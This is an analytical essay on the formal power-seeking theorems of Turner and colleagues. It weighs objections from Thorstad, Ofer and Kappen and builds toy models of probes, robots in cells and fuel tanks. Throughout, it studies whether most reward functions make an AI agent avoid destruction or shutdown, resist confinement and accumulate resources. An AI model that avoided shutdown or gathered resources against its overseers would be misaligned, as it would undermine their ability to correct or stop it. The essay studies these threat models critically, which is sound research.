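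The length of the aftermath can still affect how many goals favour destruction. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can live and hold either of two states forever, or die and leave a world that cycles through 1,000 other states. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average reward in the aftermath is very close to ½. Death is then better only if both living states have rewards below about ½, which happens a quarter of the time, compared with a third of the time if the aftermath is a single frozen state. The balance is different for goals that give 1 to a single state and 0 to all the others. Death is better for 1,000 of these goals and life for two, because when the rewarded state is in the aftermath, death gives an average reward of 0.001 per step and life gives none.

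The example is lopsided because the world is eventful only when the agent is dead. In a physical universe it is eventful either way. The probe could fly past the planet and then do nothing, and its surroundings would pass through as long a series of states as they would after a crash, only with an intact, idle probe among them. If we swap each state in the history after the crash with the state that the idle history has reached at the same moment, the first history becomes the second. Idling is then a copy of being destroyed, with the timing right, and Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate, given its usual side condition on third actions. (In a finite deterministic model each history must eventually enter a loop, and the loops have to match as well.)

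The probe's ability to idle guarantees only that survival is best for at least as many goals as destruction in each orbit of goals. If the probe can also do something that is uniquely best for some goal, such as flying on to a moon, survival is best for strictly more goals than destruction in some orbits.

### What an agent can arrange before it dies

An agent can't make choices after it is destroyed, but it may be able to choose beforehand how that happens. Suppose a robot can stay in a cell, permanently awake or permanently asleep, or blow itself up with a charge that has ten settings, each of which leaves a different permanent crater. If the twelve endings have different rewards and the robot doesn't discount future rewards, a crater is the best ending in ten of every twelve permutations of the rewards, so most goals favour the explosion. The theorems correctly imply this, because the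 set of craters contains five separate copies of the set of futures in the cell.

So we have to compare how many aftermaths the agent can select by choosing how it dies with how many outcomes it can bring about by living. Living usually offers at least as many. For example, a person who can leave a letter behind when they die can also write it and go on living. The exceptions are changes that use up the agent, as when a probe has no fuel left and can affect a planet only by falling on it.

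An agent can also extend its influence past its own death by building a machine to carry on. In a deterministic world that the agent understood completely, a machine following a fixed list of actions could do exactly what the agent would have done. The agent's destruction would then remove none of its options, so the theorems would give it no reason to avoid being destroyed. They give a reason to keep control over what happens, whether or not the original body exercises that control.

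Counting the aftermaths an agent can select also raises a problem about knowledge. Weather is chaotic, so the exact angle at which the probe enters an atmosphere might affect storms for years. There is a policy for every angle, but the agent can't predict which storms each angle would cause, so it is unclear whether a thousand angles should count as a thousand options. Turner and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with a lottery, where some policy has a person pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win.

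Their appendix therefore defines a version of POWER relative to the best policy the agent knows about. Their example has five endings, two of which are very hard to find. If the agent acts at random, its POWER is the expected value of a single draw from the rewards. Once it has learned to reach three of the endings, its POWER is the expected value of the best of three draws, and with full knowledge it is the expected value of the best of five. By this measure, having a thousand entry angles does not strengthen the case for crashing if their effects are unforeseeable.

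### Five googolplex ghosts

Several people put a related worry to Turner. A modeller may draw death as one state, they said, but it could just as well be a million states that happen to look alike to us, and in that case most goals would favour dying. Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective*, where he admits that he used to believe this. He asks why the red ghost in Pac-Man couldn't secretly be 5 googolplex different terminal states. (A googolplex is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros.)

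Turner answers that the modeller has no such freedom. An agent receives states in one encoding, such as camera images or game screens, and sends out actions in another, such as the numbers from 1 to 10. These encodings, together with the way the environment responds, determine the whole MDP. The number of game-over states in Pac-Man is therefore a matter of fact, and it is not 5 googolplex. Turner concedes that if it were, and reward functions could tell the variants apart, optimal policies would tend to die at once, "since they'd have so many choices".

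The number of game-over screens matters less than whether the player can choose among them. One step from the ghost, only one move leads to death, so in a deterministic game that move leads to only one screen, even if the game has 5 googolplex of them. Selecting one of those screens through yes-or-no choices would take more than $3 \times 10^{100}$ choices, all made before the fatal step. If the game picked the screen at random, the player would still have only one option, with an uncertain result.

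Turner's answer implies that if an agent's states are camera images, a model could use a single blank state for everything after a crash destroys the camera. The blank state is terminal, so Corollary 6.14 applies directly. But no goal in that model can concern what happens after the agent is destroyed. A goal such as keeping a forest alive for a thousand years requires states that describe the forest, and those keep changing whether or not the agent is there.

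Readers objected that somebody still has to choose the encoding. Turner agreed that the encoding needn't be unique. He said that to make a forecast, one should consider the encodings people might give an agent and the goals they might assign under each. That is a sensible way to forecast the behaviour of machines, but it means that the number of options death leaves open depends on what the agent's states describe, not on the physical universe alone. The count would change again if those states recorded every atom or every past action.

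### Dreamland

Thorstad uses extra states to make a different objection. He starts from the eight-state example with two rooms and a dead end representing shutdown, and replaces the dead end with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the visit distributions available in either room. Proposition 6.9 then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

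Dreamland doesn't have to be very large. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in any of them, because they then allow every sequence of moves that the right-hand room allows. If Dreamland has 100 states, there are 104 states where the agent could spend a lasting share of its time, 100 in Dreamland and two in each room. If those states all have different rewards and the agent doesn't discount future rewards, it enters Dreamland whenever the state with the highest reward is there, which happens in 100 of every 104 permutations.

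Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then designers could remove the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland, and a risk that is easy to remove gives little reason for alarm. Alternatively, they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states of Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he thinks it abandons the counting argument. If a hundred similar states should have no more influence than one, then we can't conclude much from the fact that a model represents shutdown as a single state.

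Turner's remarks about the ghost suggest that he would accept the implication about Dreamland, provided that the agent's encoding distinguished Dreamland's states. The mathematics gives him no reason to reject it. An agent in Dreamland still makes choices, so entering Dreamland counts as seeking power in the formal sense. Dreamland therefore models an agent that is confined but still has many choices, and it does not affect the result about destruction.

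Whether Dreamland would work as a remedy depends partly on physics. A real Dreamland would presumably be a program on a computer with limited memory and a power supply. An agent that stayed outside might be able to build a similar computer, run the same program, and still do other things. The outside world would then contain a copy of Dreamland, and most agents would favour staying out. The delay for construction would matter only to agents that discount future rewards. Most agents favour Dreamland in Thorstad's example because the alternative is two very small rooms.

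The point about similar states is harder to answer. An orbit gives equal weight to every permutation, including goals that value the forty-first sheep highly and the forty-second not at all. If we discard such goals when counting the futures in which the agent is destroyed, we must also discard them when counting those in which it survives, because many of those futures also differ only in details that hardly any goal would depend on. We would then have to compare kinds of outcome, and the theorems don't specify what the kinds are.

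### Goals that the agent doesn't have

Thorstad also questions what we can learn from the count about any actual agent. In the eight-state example, he imagines an agent that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to L1 and L2, 1 to R1 and R2, and 0 to the other three states. It shuts itself down. A patient agent would go right if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, and left if it were swapped with one of the 2s. An agent that maximises average reward strictly prefers shutdown in 321 of the orbit's 1,680 cases, or about 19% (this count isn't in Thorstad's paper). But the agent he imagines maximises its own values and not a permutation of them, so Thorstad calls the permutations motivationally inert.

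One could argue that the count matters because, with slightly different training, the agent might easily have had one of the permuted value functions. Thorstad replies that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and that it doesn't follow that he could easily have had these values reversed, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 makes 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime, but it does little to make him more likely to have become a criminal. He argues that much the same is true of a superintelligent system with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning.

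In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls a closely related problem "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an agent, but a forecast has to account for the choices those people will make. He writes that the theorems show, at most, that designers should apply some judgment.

Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They say we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They don't prove this last claim, which is about engineering.

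A defender can make a stronger case by applying the permutations to the process that produces the agent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* treats a whole training procedure as something that takes a target and produces behaviour. People want general-purpose systems that they can direct to many different tasks, and hardly any of those tasks consist of being switched off. The other members of an orbit are here other tasks someone might give a system, so the argument doesn't require that a particular agent nearly ended up with different values.

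I find no version of this reply in the proofs themselves.

The reply still needs a premise about which tasks people will choose, because those tasks are not a random sample from an orbit. A designer who wants a machine to accept shutdown can write that into every task. But Thorstad's objection concerns what agents will pursue. It doesn't affect the claim about the environment, that destruction is best for fewer of the permuted goals than survival is.

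### Chance before and after death

Chance events after the agent's death do little to weaken that claim. However many ways the future could branch, a destroyed agent still has one visit distribution, which weights each state by its probability. If the same events are equally likely around an agent that survives and idles, idling still produces a copy of that distribution.

Survival is favored even more when the agent can control what its death would leave to chance. Suppose that if the agent dies, a fair coin toss selects one of two permanent states, and if it survives, it chooses between two others. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these four states, survival has the higher expected reward in 16, death has the higher in four, and the two tie in four.

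Exact copies won't occur in real matter, because an intact probe scatters light and attracts dust differently from a cloud of fragments. For near-copies, the swap argument still gives a rough bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent maximises average reward, and the idle history would become an exact copy if we reassigned a share $\varepsilon$ of its time to different states. Then every goal that favours death by more than $2\varepsilon$ per step has its own partner that favours survival. The bound doesn't cover goals that favour death by a smaller margin, and there may be many of these if both histories spread their time over so many states that their average rewards are nearly equal.

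Apart from such near-ties, the survival result carries over to a physical universe for an agent that can survive safely and whose death would give it no special choice over what happens afterward. The result does not extend to gathering matter and energy, because a probe can avoid destruction by drifting past the planet and doing nothing. Turner and colleagues conjecture that it does extend that far, but Thorstad notes that they give no extended argument for this.

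Accidents during the agent's life are a bigger problem. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner sets aside hardware failures and gamma rays as not worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy, but they matter a great deal over cosmic times. If an agent's yearly risk of accidental destruction never falls below one in a million, it will eventually be destroyed with probability 1. Its life is then a zero fraction of the long run, so an agent that maximises average reward has reason to survive only to influence what happens after its destruction. To have any chance of lasting forever, it would have to keep reducing the risk, perhaps by making more copies of itself. That would take matter and energy, but the reason for acquiring them would come from the physics of accidents and repair, not from a relabelling of states.

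## A world described atom by atom

A modeller who groups physical arrangements into a few convenient states can always be accused of picking the grouping that gives the desired answer. One way to avoid this is to leave nothing out. Ofer, the reader who drew up the list of doubtful cases for the theorems, proposed such a model to Turner in an online exchange. Its state lists the coordinates of every atom on an Earth-like planet, and its transitions imitate the laws of physics. The agent is a sales chatbot. At each step it picks a text, which appears in the world without a physical cause, and its goal might be the total amount the customer pays.

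### Histories that never meet

Any text the chatbot sends disturbs something, whether it lights up a screen, makes a customer frown or moves some air. Ofer argued that in a world this complex the disturbance never quite disappears, so different sequences of texts always lead to different arrangements of atoms. If we draw each state as a dot and each possible move as an arrow, we get a tree whose branches split and never rejoin. Every state has the same number of branches if the chatbot chooses from the same number of texts at every step.

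If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, POWER is equal in all states at the same time step. The possible futures from each of those states have the same structure, so the best of them has the same value on average. A chatbot that has hacked most of the world's computers then has as much POWER as one that is still discussing delivery dates. Ofer concluded that POWER, calculated this way, does not match the ordinary idea of power in a world like ours.

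The equality doesn't depend on independent draws. Turner and colleagues prove that if the plans available from one state include a copy of every plan from another state that is strictly best for some goal, then the first state has at least as much POWER under most reward distributions. Two states at the same depth of Ofer's tree have plans that are copies of each other's, so neither state has more POWER under a majority of the distributions in any orbit.

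Turner accepted the mathematics but concluded that there is no instrumental convergence in such an environment, because most goals over its states don't favour any particular kind of text. Ofer had at first described the state as the text written so far, and the two misunderstood each other for some time before he restated the model in terms of atoms. The change made little difference to Turner's argument, because without its labels the tree is the same as that of an agent writing one string after another in a notebook, where no string changes how many strings are available later. If most goals favoured taking over the world in the atomic model, most would also have to favour the corresponding strings in the notebook, which Turner thought absurd.

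Ofer replied that someone at a bank might notice the fraudulent payments and stop them, so a chatbot whose actual goal is to maximise payments has a reason to take control before that happens. Turner didn't dispute that one goal might give this reason, but he argued that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, which one example can't establish.

### The action log

Ofer then used the tree to argue against the theorems. Any environment becomes a tree if we add a log that records every action the agent takes and affects nothing else. The log keeps growing, so no state can recur and no two histories can lead to the same state. A student who writes up every action on a blog that nobody reads has the same effect, if the modeller includes the blog in the state. Ofer argued that it would be very odd if an unread blog could make instrumental convergence go away.

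Turner agreed that the tendency to seek power disappears for most goals over the enlarged states, but attributed this to the goals. Goals from the original model ignore the log, and few of the possible goals over the world and the log together do so. The log also makes it easy to reward behaviour for its own sake, since a goal can give a reward of 1 if the log begins with a chosen sequence of actions and 0 otherwise. Turner challenged Ofer to write a reward function over Pac-Man's game screens that makes it optimal for a patient player to start by circling the level counterclockwise. Such functions exist, but they are much harder to find than the equivalent reward function over a log.

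Turner also objected that the log is unphysical, because it would keep recording an agent's choices after an explosion had blown the agent to pieces. Ofer replied that ordinary objects can serve as logs. If a robot moves around a room with a security camera, the video records what it did, and the video is part of the physical state. But the video would be the same whatever a dead robot chose, as Turner pointed out, so the usual reasons for avoiding death apply. Ofer had already conceded something similar. He said that where an agent can lose its influence over the world, the tree doesn't have constant branching, and POWER should generally correlate with keeping that influence.

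In Ofer's last version, the robot is trapped in a box instead of dead. The box is a tiny part of the world, and the robot is intact but can't affect anything outside, so to everyone else it might as well be dead. But each twitch of its arm still leaves a different arrangement of atoms inside the box, so the branching continues at the full rate.

Turner's appeal to physics restores the result that most goals favour avoiding destruction, but it doesn't support the claim that most goals favour avoiding confinement. A robot that twitches in a box has as many futures as a robot that rebuilds a continent when futures are counted atom by atom. Thorstad's Dreamland relied on the same feature of the count, but it needed an invented network of states, while this example needs only a box of ordinary air.

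### When one tree fits inside another

The copy condition has a simple form in a tree. The derivation below isn't part of the exchange, but it uses only the paper's definitions. Ofer's tree would grow forever, but the theorems require finitely many states, so the derivation assumes that the world freezes after some last step and each final state becomes terminal.

In a deterministic tree, every plan follows a single path from the start to an ending. A relabelling that works at every discount rate must preserve timing, so it has to send each state to another at the same depth. It also has to send paths that split at one point to paths that split at the corresponding point. It therefore carries the whole subtree behind one action onto part of the subtree behind the other, with each ending landing on an ending. Conversely, if one subtree fits inside the other in this way, swapping each of its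 states with the state it lands on gives such a relabelling. The swaps never conflict because the two subtrees share no states.

So a copy exists exactly when one subtree fits inside the other. The extra preconditions of Proposition 6.9 hold automatically, because an agent in a tree can never return to the fork and no third action can lead into either subtree. The proposition then applies at every discount rate.

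Suppose an agent can seize a power station or leave it alone, and then writes a 0 or a 1.

```
   Both branches keep splitting         One branch stops splitting

             start                                start
            /     \                              /     \
        seize     leave                      seize     leave
         / \       / \                        / \        |
        0   1     0   1                      0   1      off
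```

On the left, each subtree fits inside the other, so Proposition 6.9 holds in both directions. Every orbit therefore splits evenly between goals that favour seizing the station and goals that favour leaving it, however much electricity the station produces.

On the right, an operator switches the agent off if it leaves the station alone. The smaller subtree now fits inside the larger one, which has one more ending. Under average reward the count is the same as in the candy game, so if the three endings have different rewards, seizing the station is optimal in two thirds of the permutations. If the operator instead switched the agent off for seizing the station, leaving the station alone would be optimal in most of them. The station therefore affects the count only through its effect on whether the agent survives.

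Adding Ofer's log to the right-hand tree restores the tie if the log records the digit that the switched-off agent's policy would have written, because *off* then splits into two endings. Turner found this kind of record unphysical. If the log instead stops when the agent is switched off, the majority stays at two thirds.

A subtree with more endings doesn't always contain a copy of one with fewer. Suppose one action leads to a three-way choice and then a step with no choice, while another leads to a two-way choice and then another two-way choice. The first has three endings and the second has four, but neither subtree fits inside the other. Under average reward, the second action is optimal in four sevenths of the permutations. For an agent that discounts future reward, Proposition 6.9 doesn't show which action is optimal more often.

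The paper's model gives a living agent the same set of actions in every state. If every action already leaves its own trace, more resources can't make the agent's tree split faster. A modeller could instead give the agent a million buttons, most of which do nothing until it has built machines for them to control. Its tree would then widen as it built. But for the wider tree to contain the narrower one, the agent must not lose any choices during construction, and whether it does depends on which buttons the modeller provides.

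### What reversible laws preserve

Two worlds with every atom in the same place can have different futures if the atoms are moving differently, so a classical description needs the atoms' momenta as well as their positions to satisfy the Markov condition. It also needs to include light and anything else that carries energy.

With that repair, well-established physics seems to be on Ofer's side. In classical mechanics, Liouville's theorem states that a region of possible microstates keeps its volume as time passes, where volume is measured in the space of all positions and momenta. The region may stretch into very fine threads, but it can't shrink. The equations of motion can also run backwards, so two different microstates never arrive at the same one. Quantum mechanics has a counterpart, called unitary evolution. If $U$ carries a closed system from one time to a later one, then for any two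 of its states

$$\langle U\psi \mid U\varphi \rangle = \langle \psi \mid \varphi \rangle$$

The quantity in brackets is the overlap between the states. If the overlap is zero, a suitable measurement could tell the states apart with certainty, and the overlap stays zero forever.

Ofer drew on this when noting that any deterministic and time-reversible environment preserves the agent's whole record, except where two actions have exactly the same effect. This is right if "reversible" means that the present state alone determines the previous one, without any information about which action came in between, which is the condition needed for a tree. It is wrong if "reversible" means only that each action can be undone. For example, suppose an agent can push a ball one square clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring of three squares. Either push can be undone, but a clockwise push followed by an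 anticlockwise one leaves the ball where the opposite order would have left it, so two different histories end in the same state.

The difference arises because Liouville's theorem and unitary evolution describe closed systems, while an agent's actions in an MDP come from outside the state. If the agent is itself made of atoms and the world is deterministic, two different choices require two different microstates of the whole world, agent included. Those microstates remain different even if the ball returns to its square. The difference may survive in the agent's memory or, if the agent wipes its memory, in the heat this gives off. But each microstate has only one future, so comparing the agent's "options" means comparing slightly different worlds. Ofer acknowledged that it is unclear what the transition function should be when the computer running the agent is down, a problem of the kind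 researchers call embedded agency. The magically appearing texts were a way to avoid this problem.

For an agent outside the state, no theorem keeps the histories apart. They could meet if later actions undid every effect of the earlier ones, including the light that has already left the planet. That seems out of reach for a chatbot, and probably for anything else, so Ofer's tree is a plausible picture of a complicated world over any ordinary period. It can't be exact forever in a world with finitely many microstates, because an agent with one yes-or-no choice per second has $2^n$ histories after $n$ seconds and the states eventually run out. (The consequences of returning to old states matter mostly to an agent that never discounts.)

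Reversible laws keep the number of distinct histories from falling, but only an agent that can still act can increase it. After a probe crashes, its debris will always carry some trace of the route it took, but its history no longer branches. The survival result therefore still holds in the atomic description, while nothing in nature corresponds to the log, which multiplies histories after death.

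### Descriptions that merge histories

People describe a power station coarsely rather than atom by atom. A coarse description puts many microstates into one group and treats the group as a state, so histories that differ only in small details merge. The grouping gives a valid MDP only if, for each action, all the microstates in a group have the same chance of moving to each of the other groups. Otherwise, the next state would depend on details the description omits. Leaving out the unread blog meets this condition exactly, and describing a gas by its temperature and pressure meets it approximately.

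Several groupings can pass and still disagree about what most goals favour. Suppose that a robot can enter a cell or go out into a long street, and that it then makes ten moves and stops for good. In the street, each move is a step east or west. In the cell, each move scratches a dot or a dash on the wall. Assume that the robot maximises average reward and that all the endings have different rewards. These figures are a direct count:

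| What the description records | Endings in the cell | Endings in the street | Permutations that favour the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| every scratch and every footprint | 1,024 | 1,024 | ½ |
| only the robot's final location | 1 | 11 | 11 in 12 |
| final location and scratches, no footprints | 1,024 | 11 | about 1% |

The robot, the street and the cell are physically the same in each row. If goals can depend only on where the robot ends up, far more of them favour the street. If they can also depend on the wall, nearly all favour the cell. At full detail, the two options tie. A complete physical description therefore removes the modeller's choice of grouping, but it doesn't support the usual belief about freedom and confinement, because that belief depends on the second row and physics alone gives no reason to prefer that row.

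Turner's defence is that realistic goals resemble those in the second row, because they ignore most of the record. This is surely true of the goals people give to machines. It's less clear that it helps the theorems, whose orbits include every permutation. A goal that pays 1 whenever the robot stops where it started in the street covers 252 of the 2,048 endings in the first row, since 252 sequences of steps lead back there. Nearly every permutation scatters those 252 payments over unrelated scratches and footprints. The original goal is about a place, and the rest of its orbit consists almost entirely of goals that nobody would think to state. We could count permutations of locations only, but then we have already decided which differences matter. (Goals that depend on a few features of the world raise this difficulty again at larger scales.)

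Ofer proposed weighting goals by simplicity instead, giving more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. Arbitrary goals about the log would then count for very little. For an agent that makes twenty yes-or-no choices, a list that approves or rejects each possible history has 1,048,576 entries, and most such lists have no description shorter than the list itself. Adding an unread log should barely change what simple goals favour, since few of them would involve it.

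Turner was not convinced that this gives the result Ofer wanted. Many simple goals refer to the record of actions, such as a goal that rewards a robot for twitching forever. And in the regular tree, any weighting of goals that favours one text can be permuted to favour another equally strongly. Anyone who thinks that simple goals favour taking control therefore has to show it from the content of those goals, because it doesn't follow from the shape of the tree. Turner still expected instrumental convergence to persist for the structured goals that people specify, and suggested a simplicity weighting as one way to capture this. He and Ofer may well agree about which machines would seek power, but neither offered a proof from simplicity, which would be a different theorem.

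A description can be coarse because of the agent's limited perception as well as its goal. The theorems assume an agent that sees the complete state, which Turner and Tadepalli concede isn't possible in the real world. An agent that can't distinguish two microstates has to act the same way in both, so many plans in the atomic tree are ones no physical agent could carry out. This removes some of the surplus options, but we can't tell from it whether the cell or the street loses more.

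### Counting paths without goals

A theory that counted physical futures directly, without asking which goals they serve, would avoid the argument over permutations. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed something close to this. They imagined a force that pushes a physical system towards states from which its future is more varied. They measured variety by the entropy of paths,

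$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\, \ln \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\, \mathcal{D}x(t)$$

Here $X$ is the present state, $\tau$ is how far ahead the calculation looks, and the integral runs over every path $x(t)$ that begins at that state. The entropy is low if the system will almost certainly follow one path and high if many paths are about equally likely. ($k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units.) The force is

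$$F = T_c\, \nabla_X S_c$$

so it points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, with a strength set by $T_c$.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated this force in four simple systems. The force pushed a particle in a box to the middle. It made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and keep it balanced because, they said, the cart can easily tip an upright pole to any other angle. In a puzzle modelled on animal experiments, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In another, two discs pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach. Such behaviour appeared only if $\tau$ was longer than the system's own time scale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle, and if the force was strong enough compared with the system's internal energies. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that adaptive behaviour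 in general might come from maximising the diversity of future paths.

This looks like a physicist's version of keeping options open, and it includes no goal. If it worked, it would give a reason to expect option-seeking without relying on any relabelling of states.

The most damaging reply is a piece of algebra. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, considered a system that moves in discrete steps, each consisting of a predictable part plus Gaussian noise. The entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies that its steps contribute, and a single step contributes

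$$s_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi \det \nu + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\nu$ describes the size of the noise. If the noise is the same in every state, then every step adds the same amount wherever the system is. The total doesn't depend on the starting state, so it has no gradient and the force is zero. Kappen notes that the published examples all have noise of this kind and concludes that the theory can't explain the behaviour in them.

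Ten tosses of a fair coin give 1,024 equally likely sequences whether the person tossing stands in the middle of a room or in a corner, so the entropy of the sequences doesn't depend on the starting position. This resembles Ofer's regular tree, with chance rather than choice selecting each branch, although Kappen doesn't make the comparison. His exceptions also have parallels in the tree. Path entropy can depend on the starting state if the walls absorb the particle, just as death ends an agent's branching, but Kappen adds that any clever behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. Path entropy can also depend on the starting state if some of the system's variables are hidden, as in a coarse description. He thinks hidden variables might explain the two puzzles with discs, but not the particle in the box or the pole.

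According to Kappen, the walls in the simulations don't absorb anything. The particle bounces off them elastically, and he argues that a path that bounces is just the mirror image of one that doesn't, so bouncing leaves the entropy unchanged. This is right if the description includes momentum. If it includes only position, paths can merge near a wall. A random kick that sends a particle 1 mm into the wall and back out leaves it where a 1 mm kick away from the wall would have. A particle right at the wall therefore has only half as many distinguishable next positions, and its path entropy falls by up to $k_B \ln 2$ for that step. A force towards the middle could arise in this way, but it would come from what the description leaves out. (This calculation isn't Kappen's, and it doesn't show that the published simulation worked like that.)

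Making the steps infinitely short doesn't fix the proposal either, because the path entropy then diverges. One can instead measure the entropy relative to a reference process, and this relative entropy does vary from state to state. But Kappen points out that its value depends on the reference process and that Wissner-Gross and Freer never specify one.

Other criticisms are less relevant to the question. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): "Causal Entropic Forces"*, claims to have published the main relations a decade earlier, in a model of particles that form an elastic body. He calls the claim about path diversity "only partially true", but supports this with an alternative formalism rather than a case where the claim fails. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis attacked the work in the *New Yorker*. The science writer Philip Ball at first objected to their criticism,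 then decided he might have spoken too hastily. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), Ball describes the paper as interesting and soberly presented, and says that Marcus and Davis's main target seems to have been the claims Wissner-Gross made outside it, especially in a video for his start-up.

Even with a suitable reference process, path entropy would not measure an agent's options. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that their force vanishes if the system and its environment are deterministic, because each state then has only one future. By the power-seeking theorems' count, an agent has the most options in deterministic worlds, where it can reliably bring about whichever ending it chooses. A fair coin that the agent can't influence adds to path entropy without giving the agent a choice. A working switch gives the agent two options but adds nothing to path entropy if physics already determines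 which way the agent will flip it.

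## A fuel supply that can be burned only once

An agent with a full tank seems to have every option that an agent with an empty tank has, and it can also drive. This is roughly why people expect most goals to favour saving a resource, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources. If saving fuel always preserved a relabelled copy of the options that come from spending it, Proposition 6.9 would prove something close to that conjecture. A five-state model shows when saving fuel does preserve such a copy. The model and its figures don't come from the literature, but anyone can check them by hand.

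### A sealed tank

From *start*, the agent can burn its fuel at once, which puts the world permanently in state A. Or it can wait, which leads to state L, where the fuel is still unburnt. From L it can burn the fuel for B or for C, both of which are permanent. Suppose the tank is sealed, so the agent can also stay in L for ever. Its plans then have these visit distributions:

$$\text{burn now:}\quad \mathbf{e}_{\text{start}} + \tfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf{e}_A$$

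$$\text{wait and keep the fuel:}\quad \mathbf{e}_{\text{start}} + \tfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf{e}_L$$

$$\text{wait, then burn for B:}\quad \mathbf{e}_{\text{start}} + \gamma\,\mathbf{e}_L + \tfrac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf{e}_B$$

The plan for C looks like the plan for B. Swapping A and L turns the first plan into the second at every discount rate. The agent can't return to *start* after burning the fuel, and no third action is available there, so Proposition 6.9 applies in full. Most reward functions favour waiting, and the majority is strict in some orbits because B and C are extra options.

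The swap, though, pairs a goal of burning the fuel today with a goal of leaving it unburnt forever. The guarantee therefore depends on goals of keeping the fuel for its own sake, and an agent with such a goal would never use what it saved.

A count shows how much this matters. At $\gamma = 1/2$, leaving out the reward of *start*, which every plan collects, burning now is worth $R(A)$, keeping the fuel is worth $R(L)$, and waiting one step before burning is worth

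$$\tfrac12 R(L) + \tfrac12 \max\big(R(B), R(C)\big)$$

The rewards 10, 9, 7, 0 and 0 can be assigned to the five states in 60 distinct ways. Waiting is better in 33 of them and burning the fuel now is better in 27. In 15 of the 33, the agent never burns the fuel. That leaves 18 in which it saves the fuel for later use, fewer than the 27 in which it burns the fuel now.

### A tank that leaks

Suppose the fuel leaks, so that the agent must leave L after one step and burn the fuel for B or C. This has the same structure as the candy game, so the one-step delay makes the copy fail for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

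With the same rewards and $\gamma = 1/2$, the majority changes sides:

| Reward of A | Arrangements | Burning now is better | Waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| total | 60 | 32 | 28 |

Burning needs only one good state, whereas waiting needs two in a row. If A is worth 9, waiting yields at most 8.5, the average of 10 and 7. Burning wins 32 of the 60 arrangements for every $\gamma$ between 1/3 and 2/3, not just at ½. Above 0.7, waiting wins most arrangements in this orbit.

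More patience doesn't restore the guarantee. For any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, some orbit has the same 70 to 50 split against waiting that the candy game had at $\gamma = 1/2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, one such orbit has five rewards that fall short of the best by 0, 1, 200, 40,000 and 8,000,000. With gaps this large, even one step in a much worse state loses more reward than the best ending can make up. Waiting is then better only if both L and the better of B and C have higher rewards than A, which happens in 50 of the 120 permutations.

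A weaker tendency to favor waiting remains. If each reward is an independent random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, waiting is better with probability $1/2 + \gamma/6$, the same as in the candy game. At $\gamma = 1/2$, that is 7/12. With the sealed tank, the probability is $1/2 + \gamma/4$, which is 5/8 at the same $\gamma$.

These figures are consistent with the count of 32 to 28, because independent draws average over all orbits, and the orbits that favour waiting outweigh the rest. Turner and colleagues point out that permuting the states leaves such a distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. If the tank leaks, the majority no longer holds in every orbit, so anyone who claims that most goals favour saving has to defend a particular distribution.

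### How slow a leak has to be

Real stores rarely empty in one step. Suppose the agent can try to keep the fuel in L, but at each step there is a probability $p$ that it all leaks away and leaves the world in a permanent *empty* state. Any positive $p$ spoils the exact copy, because the plan of keeping the fuel now divides its time between two states. The share of discounted time after *start* that falls in the wrong one is

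$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}$$

The rough bound for near-copies of a destroyed probe carries over, with the margin of $2\varepsilon$ now measured in discounted average reward per step.

The size of $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on how the store's leak rate, $p$, compares with the agent's discount rate, $1-\gamma$. Take a store with a one-in-a-million chance of leaking away each year. For an agent that discounts by 1% a year, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0001 and the leak barely matters. For an agent that discounts by one part in a billion a year, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.999 and the bound is useless. The store thus supports the argument only for the impatient agent, although the case for saving is usually made about patient ones.

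The model also assumes that what the agent makes by burning the fuel lasts forever. If the product decays too, its decay may match the leak. Suppose the burnt world passes through states A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on while the unburnt store runs down through L₁, L₂, L₃, and both histories stop changing at the same step. Swapping each A with the L of the same number then restores an exact copy at every discount rate, just as an idle probe's history can match a wreck's. So leakage breaks the copy only when the product is described as more durable than the store, as when a statue is compared with a burning star.

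A finer description can introduce a different obstacle. An agent that burns its fuel usually gets choices soon afterward, such as where to drive, while an agent that saves its fuel makes those choices later. An early choice after spending then needs an equally early counterpart after saving, which may not exist.

### When the same uses are available today

The five-state model also favours waiting by making B and C available only to an agent that waits. But the later uses of a fuel are often the same as its present ones.

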